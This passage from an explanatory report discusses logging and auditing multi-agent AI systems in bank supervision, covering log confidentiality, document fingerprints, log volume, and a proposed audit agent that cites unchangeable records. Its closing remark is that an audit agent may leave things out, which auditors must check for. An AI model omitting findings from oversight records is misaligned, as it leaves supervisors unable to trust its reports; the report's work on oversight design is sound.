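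Confidentiality is harder, because a complete log of case A contains large parts of the bank's board minutes and the authority's unfinished opinions about the bank. Anyone who steals the log has most of the supervisory file. If the authority uses an outside provider, the provider may have a copy too. In case B, the log names customers whom the bank suspects of crimes, most of whom are innocent. The OCC's framework recognises the general issue and suggests that banks govern prompts, outputs and logs as data, including how long they keep them.

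An authority can reduce the exposure by logging a reference to each document instead of its text, along with a digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the document. An auditor with the right permissions can then retrieve the original and confirm that it is the version the agents read. This works only if the archive keeps old versions, and it does not help with messages between agents, which quote and paraphrase the documents.

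The logs are also far too long to read. Half a megabyte of text is about 80,000 words, and case B produces 10,000 logs of that size a day. Even one review in case A could generate more text than an examiner could read in a month. Keeping every log therefore does little for oversight unless people can search them.

Auditors can use ordinary software to answer many important questions, such as which runs used a withdrawn model or which findings an examiner approved within a minute. The software can also flag every message that was shortened before it reached the next agent, which would have caught the lost footnote. For questions that require interpretation, Ren and colleagues propose an audit agent that works only from records it cannot change and cites a record for every statement. An auditor could check those citations quickly, but would still have to search the log independently for anything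 the agent left out.
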